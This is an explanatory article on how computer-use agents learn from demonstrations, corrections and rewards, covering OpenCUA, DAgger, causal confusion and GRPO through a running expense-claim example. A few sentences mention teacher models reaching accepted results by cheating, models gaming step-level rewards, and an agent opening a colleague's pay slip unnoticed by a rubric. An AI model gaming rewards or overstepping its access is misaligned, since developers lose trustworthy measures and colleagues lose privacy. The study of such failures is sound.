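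To measure the effect of this longer reasoning, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on two versions of about 17,000 trajectories. The model completed 11.5% of the OSWorld tasks when trained with short thoughts and 15.3% when trained with longer thoughts that checked earlier steps. Both versions contained some reasoning, so the experiment measures the benefit of better reasoning rather than of any reasoning at all. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since three runs of the later OpenCUA-7B model, limited to 15 steps, scored between 23.1% and 26.2%.

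The format of the reasoning mattered too. The model scored 13.1% when every training example had only a thought and an action. It scored 18.5% when trained on a mixture of those examples, examples that also had a screen description, and examples with only the action.

The researchers then varied what the mixture-trained model wrote while it worked. It reached 18.5% when it wrote a thought before each action and 16.9% when it wrote only the action. Much of the benefit may come from training on the reasoning, even if the agent doesn't write it out later. The model reached 17.6% when it described the whole screen first, perhaps because the descriptions included many items irrelevant to the task.

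The best result in the paper, 45.0% for OpenCUA-72B, is weaker evidence of what written reasoning contributes because so much else changed. This model has 72 billion weights, about ten times as many as Qwen2-VL-7B. It trained on more human demonstrations, extra data about locating items on a screen, and 8,000 trajectories in which OpenAI's o3 did the tasks with help from another model. It could also take up to 100 steps. It was tested on OSWorld-Verified, which the developers released in July 2025 after repairing faulty tasks in the original benchmark, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. The model scored 5.0% on this version before the training, so the recipe as a whole clearly worked.

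The reasoning is also Claude's rather than the trainer's, because Claude was given the action and wrote a plausible reason for it. If the trainer clicked "Submit" because $241.58 is below the $250 limit, Claude might have written that the form was complete. The agent would then learn the right action but the wrong reason for it. Trainers could prevent this by noting their own reasons at such steps, but that would slow down the recording.

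Computer-use scores have risen quickly since OpenCUA. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results last updated on 7 August, ranks an agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reports that the agent also leads the separate ranking for agent frameworks, so the score is for a model with additional software around it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run in the category for models without extra channels for reading or controlling the screen.

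These figures count only the final result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) uses more than 2,800 intermediate goals to check agents' progress toward it. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Agents do much worse on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. The highest full-completion rate listed by Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That is above the 20.6% Claude Opus 4.8 reached in June, but the list mixes different step limits and versions of the test. None of these scores measures how much demonstrations contributed to an agent's performance.

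### Demonstrations from people and from models

Human demonstrations can be cheap. The 22,000 tasks in AgentNet cost about $20,000 to record, which is less than a dollar each, or about $9 an hour at roughly ten tasks an hour. Adding the reasoning cost another $0.60 per task. Barber and Denain found far higher prices for reinforcement learning tasks, which also need a working environment and a grader.

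The main limit was time, as the recording took six months even with more than 600 part-time annotators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators, many of them students, didn't always know the best method. If an annotator clicks through five menus where an experienced user would press a shortcut, the model will learn to click through the menus.

In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to design and record about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, including the 3D modelling program Blender and the accounting program GnuCash. They kept the pointer's path and the complete video, which runs to about 55 hours, or an average of about 20 seconds per task.

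Nayak and colleagues criticise OpenCUA for reducing recordings to separate screenshots, because this removes what the user sees between actions. The loss probably matters little for filling in a form, but could matter for dragging a shape into position. They leave the comparison between training on video and on screenshots to future experiments. The reasoning in their own collection also comes from a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote almost 500 words for each step. Although a person made every click, most of the text that a student model would learn from is this generated reasoning.

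The same researchers tested OpenCUA-32B on this specialised software. A person judged 576 of its predicted steps and found 57.6% of them correct. The model chose a suitable action in 85.9% of the steps, but when the action needed a position on the screen, it hit the right item only 52.4% of the time. In a separate automatic test, the share of clicks and drags that landed close to the recorded position ranged from 3.6% in one application to 73.3% in another, and the model did better on interfaces that looked like web pages. Demonstrations from common office programs evidently don't prepare a model for all specialised software. The expense agent might handle a new web portal fairly well but still struggle with the firm's old accounting program.

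A teacher model can produce demonstrations at any hour, in any environment built for it. It can also supply its own reasoning, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. But it makes different mistakes from a person. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that even strong models repeated themselves, wrote commands that the software couldn't read, called tools that didn't exist and didn't retry after errors. The MiroMind team used fixed rules to remove such trajectories. For an earlier stage of training, the team took single steps from successful trajectories, had them rewritten to a higher standard and trained only on the rewritten versions.

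The team also sorted the questions by difficulty. Early stages such as supervised fine-tuning used questions that weaker agents could answer, and later stages such as reinforcement learning used those that stronger agents got wrong. This makes sense because a teacher can't demonstrate a task it never completes.

Fixed rules can reject a malformed command but can't detect a wrong amount in an expense claim. Yuan and colleagues check the result instead. In one of their methods, a model first explores the software and finds something that can be done in it. The system then writes a request for that result, resets the software and has the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carry out the request using notes from the exploration. If the task changes something in the software, the trajectory must end in the same relevant state as the exploration. The training example leaves out the notes, so the student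 has to work without them.

Because the model has already reached the result once, the task must be possible, whereas human task writers need a second person to establish that. But a possible task isn't always realistic or permitted. A model exploring an expense portal might submit a claim that includes minibar charges, and unless the environment contains the firm's policy, the check would accept an identical claim. A teacher model can also reach an accepted result by cheating, and a student model can pick up hidden traits from its teacher that such checks don't test for.

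### How many demonstrations are enough

In the OpenCUA experiments, models improved with more demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-7B completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks after training on 7,000 trajectories from Ubuntu, the operating system the benchmark uses. With 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it completed 18.5%. Recordings from other systems therefore helped, although those from the benchmark's own system helped more.

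Returns diminished as the number of demonstrations grew. Averaged over three benchmarks, performance rose by 72% when the Ubuntu set grew from 3,000 to 10,000 trajectories, and by 125% when the Windows and macOS set grew from 3,000 to 14,000. Over this range, both results are close to a square-root relationship, in which four times as many demonstrations double the success rate.

A smaller collection can still produce better results than a much larger one. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B twice with the same settings, once on their 30,395 verified trajectories and once on Toucan-1.5M, the larger, public collection.

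| Test | Before training | Toucan-1.5M | Davinci-Tool data |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 52.4 | 77.7 | 85.1 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn (series of function calls) | 30.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| MCP-Atlas (tools from many different services) | 16.9 | 22.5 | 52.8 |

This shows that size alone doesn't decide the outcome. The collections also contain different tasks and tools, so the comparison can't establish whether verification made the difference.

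Adding good data can lower a model's score on one test while raising it on another. Yuan and colleagues first trained the model only on tasks from individual simulated services, and it scored 82.0 on τ²-bench. When they added 13,824 verified trajectories from existing software, that score fell to 79.4, but the BFCL score rose from 54.5 to 57.6. Using all three of their data sources gave the best results on every test, but the researchers could only find that out by trying the combinations.

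They also used their simulated tasks to compare actions. They returned the software to a saved state, let the trained model try different actions from there, and checked which attempts succeeded. Training the model to prefer the successful action over the unsuccessful one in just 1,150 pairs raised its scores on the three tests by 2.2 to 3.4 points. Unlike a demonstration, each pair also shows the model an action that didn't work in the same situation.

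A narrow job needs far fewer original demonstrations. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues trained a small model to repair faulty planning problems by choosing one of 21 helper programs at each step. The teacher model, GPT-5-mini, produced about 200 trajectories that ended in a plan that a formal checker accepted. The researchers rephrased the problems and renamed the objects to make about 5,000 trajectories, which they had a model judge. The small model matched or exceeded its teacher's success rate, and the cost of choosing the helpers fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task.

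Mangannavar and colleagues call the filtering essential. But an accepted trajectory can include a useless step and still end well, so they go a little too far in treating every decision in it as correct. The 5,000 trajectories also contain less variety than their number suggests. Renaming a hotel in an expense claim teaches the agent to handle a new name, but not a bill in a foreign currency.

The expense agent has more possible actions than a model choosing from 21 programs, but it needs to learn far less than an agent for all office software. A few hundred recordings of varied claims, including ordinary lunches, hotel bills with personal items, foreign receipts and claims above the limit, would probably teach it more than thousands of recordings of lunch claims. The firm can check whether it has enough recordings by training on 100, then 200, then 400, and seeing whether the agent is still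 improving on claims it hasn't seen.

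## Why does an agent that copies its trainer well still go wrong on its own?

ALVINN, the network that learned to steer a van by copying a human driver, turned a coarse camera image of the road into a steering direction. Five minutes of human driving gave it enough examples to take over. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a weakness of this method. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never contain a view from near the edge or the steering that would bring the van back. When the network drives alone, it sometimes strays from the middle, and it has had no training in how to return.

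Researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets when it acts. It affects agents more than most other uses of machine learning because an agent's actions partly determine what it sees next. One small deviation can put it in a situation that no trainer recorded.

The expense trainer always attaches the right file, so the portal accepts every receipt in her demonstrations. One day the agent attaches a bank statement by mistake, and the portal rejects it with an error message that never appeared in the demonstrations. The policy still gives each possible action a probability, but the demonstrations don't show which action is right here. The agent may attach the same file again or keep clicking "Submit".

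Pomerleau used software to make 14 extra examples from each camera image, so the driver didn't have to swerve. The software shifted the image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, and calculated the steering that would return the van to the centre from each position. A program could do the same for some office errors, for instance by putting the wrong category into a recorded form and teaching the agent to correct it. But the right response to a rejected receipt may be to look for another file, ask the employee or stop, and no formula can determine which.

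### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the damage from such errors grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step that goes wrong adds 1 to the total damage, and the agent chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that occur in the trainer's own runs.

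Until its first error, the agent is in the same situations as the trainer, so the chance that its first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, the demonstrations are no guide, and the agent may lose every step from there to the end. An error at step 1 then costs T steps, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

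which is on the order of T²ε. If the agent recovers at once, each error costs only one step and the expected loss is Tε.

The table assumes that the agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step while it is on course. In the last column, it never gets back on course after an error.

| Steps in the task | Chance of a run without errors | Steps lost with immediate recovery | Steps lost with no recovery |
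|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 493 | 0.7% | 4.9 | 395 |

The last row uses the length of the conference expense claim task in OSWorld 2.0. Without recovery, a 100-step task loses about 19 times as many steps as a 20-step task, although it is five times as long. The growth eventually slows because a run can't lose more steps than it has.

Real tasks fall in between. The agent can change a wrong category with a few clicks, but it may not be able to take back a payment. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The expected loss over T steps is then at most uTε, where ε is the agent's error rate. If every error takes at most three steps to repair, an agent with a 1%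 error rate loses at most three steps on average in a task of 100.

But this second formula uses ε differently, for the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. An agent that is wrong on 1% of ordinary screens might be wrong half the time after a rejected receipt. So even when a task allows recovery, the agent still has to know how to recover.

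### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the expert's advice on those situations:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and supervised training on her demonstrations produces a first policy.
2. The agent uses this policy to attempt the task, while software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of these situations.
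4. Training on all the old and new examples together produces the next policy.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether she agrees with the agent's action and, if not, what the agent should have done. After the receipt is rejected, the agent might click "Submit" again. The expert labels that screen with "Remove the file", so the next policy has an example to follow there.

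The first policies can be so poor that they reach situations no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose some of the actions in the early rounds. But they found that the simple version, in which the agent acts alone from the second round, often worked best.

They prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself is close to that of the best single policy for all the situations collected. If the task is recoverable, the expected loss then grows in proportion to T instead of T². This basic guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. The guarantee is also weak if even the best available policy can't match the expert in those situations. For today's agents, the proof gives a reason to expect an improvement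 but doesn't guarantee one.

The method uses a lot of the expert's time. If the expense agent files 100 claims of 20 steps in each round, the trainer has to label 2,000 screens per round. At ten seconds per screen, 20 rounds would take her about 111 hours and cost about $5,600 at $50 an hour. When data is limited, the number of rounds in Ross and colleagues' simplest guarantee grows with the square of the number of steps in a task, instead of in proportion to the number of steps, though a developer can stop as soon as the agent is good enough. Labelling is also slow because the trainer has to work out what the agent did before each screen.

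The expert's effort matters much less when the expert is a program. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

### When copying is enough

Plain copying can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain conditions, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Their result applies to the logarithmic loss, the one that ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses. After training on n demonstrations, the agent's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

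8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward for a task, and |Π| is the number of different policies that the model could represent. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

If a claim is simply right or wrong, R is 1. If the model could represent a million policies and δ is 5%, then with 1,000 demonstrations the agent's success rate would be at most 14 percentage points below the trainer's, whether a claim takes 20 steps or 100. A language model can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula gives no useful figure for a real agent. If each step earns a separate reward, R and the possible loss grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

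The proof compares whole runs. The agent's run and the expert's are the same until the two first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at least once doesn't depend on which of them is in control. Enough demonstrations make that chance small, and a run that contains a disagreement can lose no more than R. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Ross and Bagnell calculate how much an agent can lose at a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues calculate how much it can lose after a given number of demonstrations.

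The expense agent meets only some of the conditions for this result:

| Condition | Does the expense agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training uses the logarithmic loss | Yes |
| The same weights choose the action at every step | Yes |
| The expert always takes the same action in the same situation | No, because trainers differ and teacher models choose partly at random |
| The model can represent the expert's policy | Probably only roughly |

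Copying is harder when the expert acts differently in the same situation. For claims that are simply right or wrong, the possible loss still doesn't depend on the number of steps, but halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When each step earns a separate reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues show that methods such as DAgger can't prevent this growth in general.

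The last condition is the most doubtful. A trainer may leave a lunch out of an expense claim because a colleague told her on the phone that the client had paid. A policy that sees only the screen can't copy that decision, because the screen doesn't show what the colleague said. A small student model may also be unable to reproduce everything a large teacher does. For some kinds of mismatch, the formula can then depend on the length of the task again.

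Foster and colleagues' experiments don't show whether real agents meet this condition. The learner had the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the loss didn't increase significantly as tasks got longer. It did increase in an exercise in closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers explain by saying that longer sequences require a more complex policy. Expense claims are probably more like the bracket exercise than the walking simulation, because a longer claim usually has more rules and documents to keep track of.

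The theorem by Foster and colleagues gives good reason to think that copying need not fail on long tasks. It doesn't show that today's agents avoid the problem, and Foster and colleagues expect interaction with the expert to remain useful in practice. One reason is that a correction can be much simpler than the behaviour it replaces. For example, the trainer may search her emails in an order that depends on what she remembers of the trip. The agent doesn't have to copy that order if it learns to compare the form with the receipts before submitting it.

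### Corrections inside the agent's own attempts

Language agents drift away from the experts they copy. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this in agents that repair software bugs, in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. Two student models had trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert. To compare the students' runs with Claude's, the researchers ran each model 50 times on a sample of ten bugs and used another model to convert the full history at each turn into 4,096 numbers.

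The difference shrank slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random samples of Claude's own runs stayed close to each other, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. Thousands of demonstrations hadn't prevented this drift, though the measurement doesn't show how many failures the drift caused.

Lauffer and colleagues then adapted DAgger for these agents. In the original method, the expert suggests one action for each situation, and it is hard to test whether that action would have led to a solution. In the new version, the student starts the repair and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to the 30th. The expert receives the student's history, with no sign that another model produced it, and continues to the end. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success, and then the expert found and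 fixed it.

Unit tests then check the repair, and only successful runs go into the training data. The researchers leave the student's own actions out of the loss, as OpenCUA does with flawed steps. They also remove runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row.

The larger student, with 32 billion weights, achieved these results on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real software problems:

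| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the student's initial training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| Corrections, but also training on the student's own steps | 31.8% |
| Corrections, but keeping the repetitive runs | 36.4% |

A mixture of 1,922 demonstration and correction trajectories worked better than 3,000 full demonstrations, which is good evidence that agents learn something from corrections that they don't learn from demonstrations. Demonstrations were still necessary, since the mixture worked better than either kind alone in early experiments.

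Most of the benefit disappeared when training included the student's own steps, even though all those runs ended in a successful repair. Repetitive runs also did damage, although they made up only 3.6% of the sample. Some bugs were so easy that an agent could fix them even after reading the same file over and over.

The student seemed to learn more when the expert took over later rather than earlier. With equal amounts of data, the student solved 31.0% of the problems after training on takeovers in turns 0 to 6 and 32.6% after training on takeovers in turns 16 to 30. This fits the idea that the student most needs help far from the demonstrated path, but the difference is only eight problems. The comparison with other models is also uncertain, because an earlier model of the same size had a published score of 40.2% but scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it in their own set-up.

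*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) belongs to a newer group of methods in which a teacher model guides a student on text the student wrote. It cites both DAgger and these corrections.

Lauffer and colleagues suggest that people could also provide the corrections, but their experiments used only models. The expense agent's trainer would watch an attempt and take control when the portal rejects the bank statement. She would replace the statement with the receipt and finish the claim. A robot trainer can likewise take over when a robot arm drops a cup. In both cases, the recording shows an expert acting in a situation that the agent produced.

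A takeover requires fewer human actions than DAgger. If the agent goes wrong at step 15 of 20, the trainer performs about six steps instead of labelling all 20. But she also has to watch the claims the agent handles correctly. With an error rate of 1% per step, only about one claim in five or six contains an error, so she would watch five or six claims for each correction.

The trainer also has to notice the error. A rejected receipt is obvious, but an amount entered as $241.85 instead of $241.58 looks normal. If she notices it three steps later, her corrections will show the agent how to repair a nearly finished form, but not how to enter the right amount in the first place. As the agent improves, it stops making some old mistakes and starts making new ones, so she has to keep collecting corrections.

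### Learning from wrong turns without an expert

The agent's mistakes can be useful even when nobody is available to correct them. In the method Zhang and colleagues call early experience, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action in each situation from the demonstrations. Software carries out these alternatives and records what happens. For example, when an agent that books flights enters an invalid date, the website returns an error message.

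Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways. The first is to train the model to predict what will appear on the screen after each action. This familiarises the model with the software before ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, which masks the observations so that the model doesn't learn to predict them. With 300 demonstrated claims of 20 steps each and five alternatives at each step, the expense agent would have 30,000 extra outcomes to learn from, compared with 6,000 demonstrated steps.

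The other way is to have the model compare the expert's action with the alternatives and write why the expert's was better. If clicking "Submit" too soon produced a message about a missing receipt, the explanation might be that the receipt has to be attached first. The model then trains on both the explanation and the expert's action.

Both approaches consistently outperformed plain copying in eight environments, including websites and tasks with several tools. They achieved similar or better results with half the demonstrations or fewer. Agents that started with early experience also did better after later training on scored attempts. Early experience is therefore attractive for a firm that has a copy of its portal but limited trainer time.

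The method covers fewer situations than corrections do, because each alternative begins in a situation that the expert reached and goes only one step away from it. The agent can learn that attaching a bank statement produces a red message, but no expert shows it what to do next. Some alternatives, such as pressing Tab instead of clicking the next field, are also as good as the expert's choice. An explanation of why the expert's choice was better would then teach the agent a false reason.

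### The right action for the wrong reason

An agent can match its trainer's actions while relying on the wrong cue. The first version of ALVINN produced a steering direction and a second output indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The network received the previous value of this second output as an input. Because the road's relative brightness rarely changes from one image to the next, the network could usually have been right about it by repeating that input and ignoring the camera. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* that he gave this input random values early in training, which forced the network to use the image.

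*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this as a general problem of learning by copying. The recordings contain everything the expert saw, but they don't show which parts made her act. A model can therefore rely on something that merely accompanies the real reason.

For example, whenever the expense trainer decides to send a claim to a manager, she first types the manager's name in the notes field. In her recordings, a name in the notes predicts the click on "Send to manager" just as well as an amount above $250 does. An agent that has learned to rely on the notes will get every recorded claim right. But when an employee mentions his manager in the notes of a $40 claim, the agent will send the claim to the manager for approval.

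This mistake is hard to detect with recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, point out that such agents have a low loss on recorded data but perform poorly when they act. If the firm sets aside a tenth of its recordings as a test, the agent will pass, because the trainer typed the same notes in those recordings. More recordings of her usual routine won't help either.

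Agents are especially likely to rely on their own previous action. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) explains that an expert's successive actions are often so similar that a standard agent learns to copy the last one. Suppose the trainer scrolls six times to read a long policy. An agent that always scrolls after scrolling will correctly predict what the trainer does after five of the six scrolls, but on its own it will never stop scrolling.

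Lauffer and colleagues' agents had a similar problem. In runs where the larger student failed without submitting a repair, a model classified 58% of the failures as getting stuck in a loop. Copying the previous action could explain some of these loops, but the experiments didn't test that, and long histories or a poor search strategy could also cause them.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues separate the observation into factors, such as the amount, the category and the notes, train policies that rely on different combinations of these factors, and then let the agent act to find out which combination works. Ten factors already give 1,024 combinations. The researchers tested the remedy only in simplified settings, though they saw signs of the problem in more natural ones.

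Later methods make narrower assumptions or collect different information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with only one misleading cue, the previous action, so it can work from recordings without letting the agent act. Pfrommer and colleagues varied a task's starting situation to find out which features the agent can safely ignore, and tested this on two simple control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look during a demonstration and uses their gaze to guide the agent's training. This could help with the expense claim if the trainer looks at the amount before she decides, although she would probably look at the notes while typing in them, too.

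The trainer can prevent some of this confusion without any special method. She can demonstrate a $310 claim with empty notes and a $40 claim whose notes name a manager, so that only a rule based on the amount fits every example. DAgger and takeovers can produce such examples even if she hasn't thought to vary the notes. If the agent sends such a $40 claim to the manager, she corrects it, and the new example contradicts the false rule.

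The problem remains when people compare attempts instead of demonstrating the task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a model had to learn what people wanted from their preferences. Even with many comparisons, the model could attribute those preferences to the wrong features.

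## How do trainers turn their judgement of an attempt into a reward?

A trainer who takes over from the expense agent shows it the right actions, but when she scores its attempts, she provides only a number, called a reward. She can produce this number by choosing between two attempts, filling in a rubric, writing a test program or marking individual steps, and each method measures something slightly different.

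### What the agent practises in

Barber and Denain distinguish environments from tasks. An environment consists of the actions an agent can take and everything that determines their effects, such as files and the state of the simulated application. Developers often receive it as a container, a package that runs the same way on any machine. A task adds an instruction and a grader. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often has only one task, because setting up another project with another bug takes little work.

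The expense agent can click, type, scroll and open files in the copied portal. In the hotel claim, the bill is for $286.40 and the correct amount is $241.58. Every attempt at this claim has to start from the same state. If the first attempt's claim stayed in the portal, the second might fail as a duplicate, and its score wouldn't measure how well the agent did the task.

### Choosing between two attempts

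The trainer's simplest job is to look at two finished claims and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any attempt a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that trainers will split evenly. For it to predict that 80% of them will prefer claim A, A's score has to be about 1.39 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using the same logarithmic loss as supervised fine-tuning. The reward model can then score new attempts without the trainer.

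The formula puts all attempts on a single scale. If 80% of trainers prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, it predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. This prediction may be wrong if some trainers care most about the amount and others about a clear note.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so the trainer's choices don't show whether either claim is acceptable. Suppose one attempt claims $286.40 and the other $244.90, which leaves out the minibar but not its tax. The trainer correctly picks the second, although the firm should reject both. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length and formatting.

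### Scoring against a rubric

Once a person or a model has checked an attempt against a rubric, the reward can be a weighted average. Gunjal and colleagues calculate it as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. With those weights, a rubric for the hotel claim could look like this:

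| Criterion | Weight | Claims $286.40, submits directly | Claims $241.58, sends to manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount leaves out the minibar and its tax | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| The category is "Lodging" and the bill is attached | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| The note names the business trip | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| The claim doesn't go to a manager needlessly | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.69 |

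The first attempt overcharges the firm by $44.82 and the second wastes a minute of a manager's time, yet their rewards are almost equal. Giving the amount a weight of 3 would change the rewards to 0.39 and 0.82. The trainer could also give no credit when the amount is wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving a judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. This worked best overall and avoids tuning the weights by hand, but it makes a low rating harder to trace to a particular mistake. With either method, the score covers only what the rubric mentions, so this rubric wouldn't penalise an agent that also opened a colleague's pay slip.

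### Test programs and step scores

For the hotel claim, a test program would look in the portal's database for one new claim with the amount 241.58, the category "Lodging", the right attachment and the status "submitted". It should also check that older claims haven't changed. It would return 1 if every check passed and 0 otherwise. Similarly, graders for programming tasks often run some tests that the repair should make pass and others that passed before and must still pass.

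Such a program is cheap to run and always applies the same standard. But it gives a claim for $241.85 the same zero as an attempt that never opened the portal. It also can't check whether an auditor would understand the note. Similarly, a researcher told Barber and Denain that many coding solutions may pass the tests, but some are better engineered than others.

Step scores give credit for each step an agent completes. The trainer might award 0.2 for opening the policy, 0.2 for reaching the hotel rules, 0.4 for typing the right amount and 0.2 for submitting the claim. An attempt that gets the amount wrong still earns something for finding the rule. But the scores also reflect how the trainer would do the task. An agent that finds the rule with a search box might miss the points for opening the policy, while one that opens the policy, scrolls to the right page and stops would earn 0.4 without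 producing anything useful. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which step-level rewards led to better reasoning than rewards for the final answer alone, and others in which models learned to game step-level rewards.

### How scores change the policy

A reward of 0.69 doesn't by itself show whether the agent should do more or less of what it did. The answer depends on how well it usually does on that task. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, finds out by running several attempts at the same task and comparing them. Each attempt gets an advantage:

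A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the expense agent makes eight attempts at the hotel claim, and the test program accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the text from the two successes and less likely to write the text from the six failures, in proportion to these advantages.

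The advantages depend on how many of the attempts succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

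Two safeguards keep one lucky group of attempts from changing the policy too much. Clipping limits how far an update can move an action's probability. With Bansal and colleagues' upper limit of 28%, an update stops raising a probability of 0.05 once it reaches 0.064. The second safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier version of the model.

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent attached the wrong file, noticed and then filed a correct claim, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Over many attempts this should partly average out, because wrong files will be more common in failed attempts. Step scores can help by identifying the bad step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another method, usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each situation. An action then gets credit according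 to whether things went better or worse than the critic predicted.

### Why trainers tune difficulty

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that all G attempts in a group get the same score is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table gives the share of groups that the agent learns from because they contain both successes and failures.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
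|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 70% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

At a 2% pass rate, eight attempts have about a 15% chance of including at least one success, and 64 attempts have about a 73% chance. But running 64 attempts takes eight times as much computing, so adjusting the task can be cheaper.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, as well as the target of one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks the agent always fails can become learnable as it improves. Developers might drop a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. The table shows that such a task still produces mixed groups, so they would probably drop it because the agent has little left to learn from it.

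If the expense agent never gets the hotel claim right, the trainer can start the agent with the policy already open at the hotel rules, or put the minibar charge on its own line. Once the agent usually succeeds, she can remove this help and add a foreign currency. She shouldn't make the task easier by writing "subtract $44.82" in the instruction, because the agent would practise typing in a number it was given instead of finding it on the bill.

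The order of tasks matters too. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in five environments, including a web shop and a simulated household. Training on easy tasks before hard ones beat the reverse order in nine of ten comparisons, but it beat every other schedule in only five. Sometimes training on hard tasks alone worked best. An easy-to-hard order is still a sensible default for developers.

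Partial credit also helps, because failed attempts at the same task can then get different scores. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a group of eight attempts for each question. Scores differed in 6.5% of the groups when the reward was 0 or 1, and in 44% when it was graded. Even with the graded reward, more than half of the groups had identical scores and so produced no training signal.

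### What experts' rubrics add

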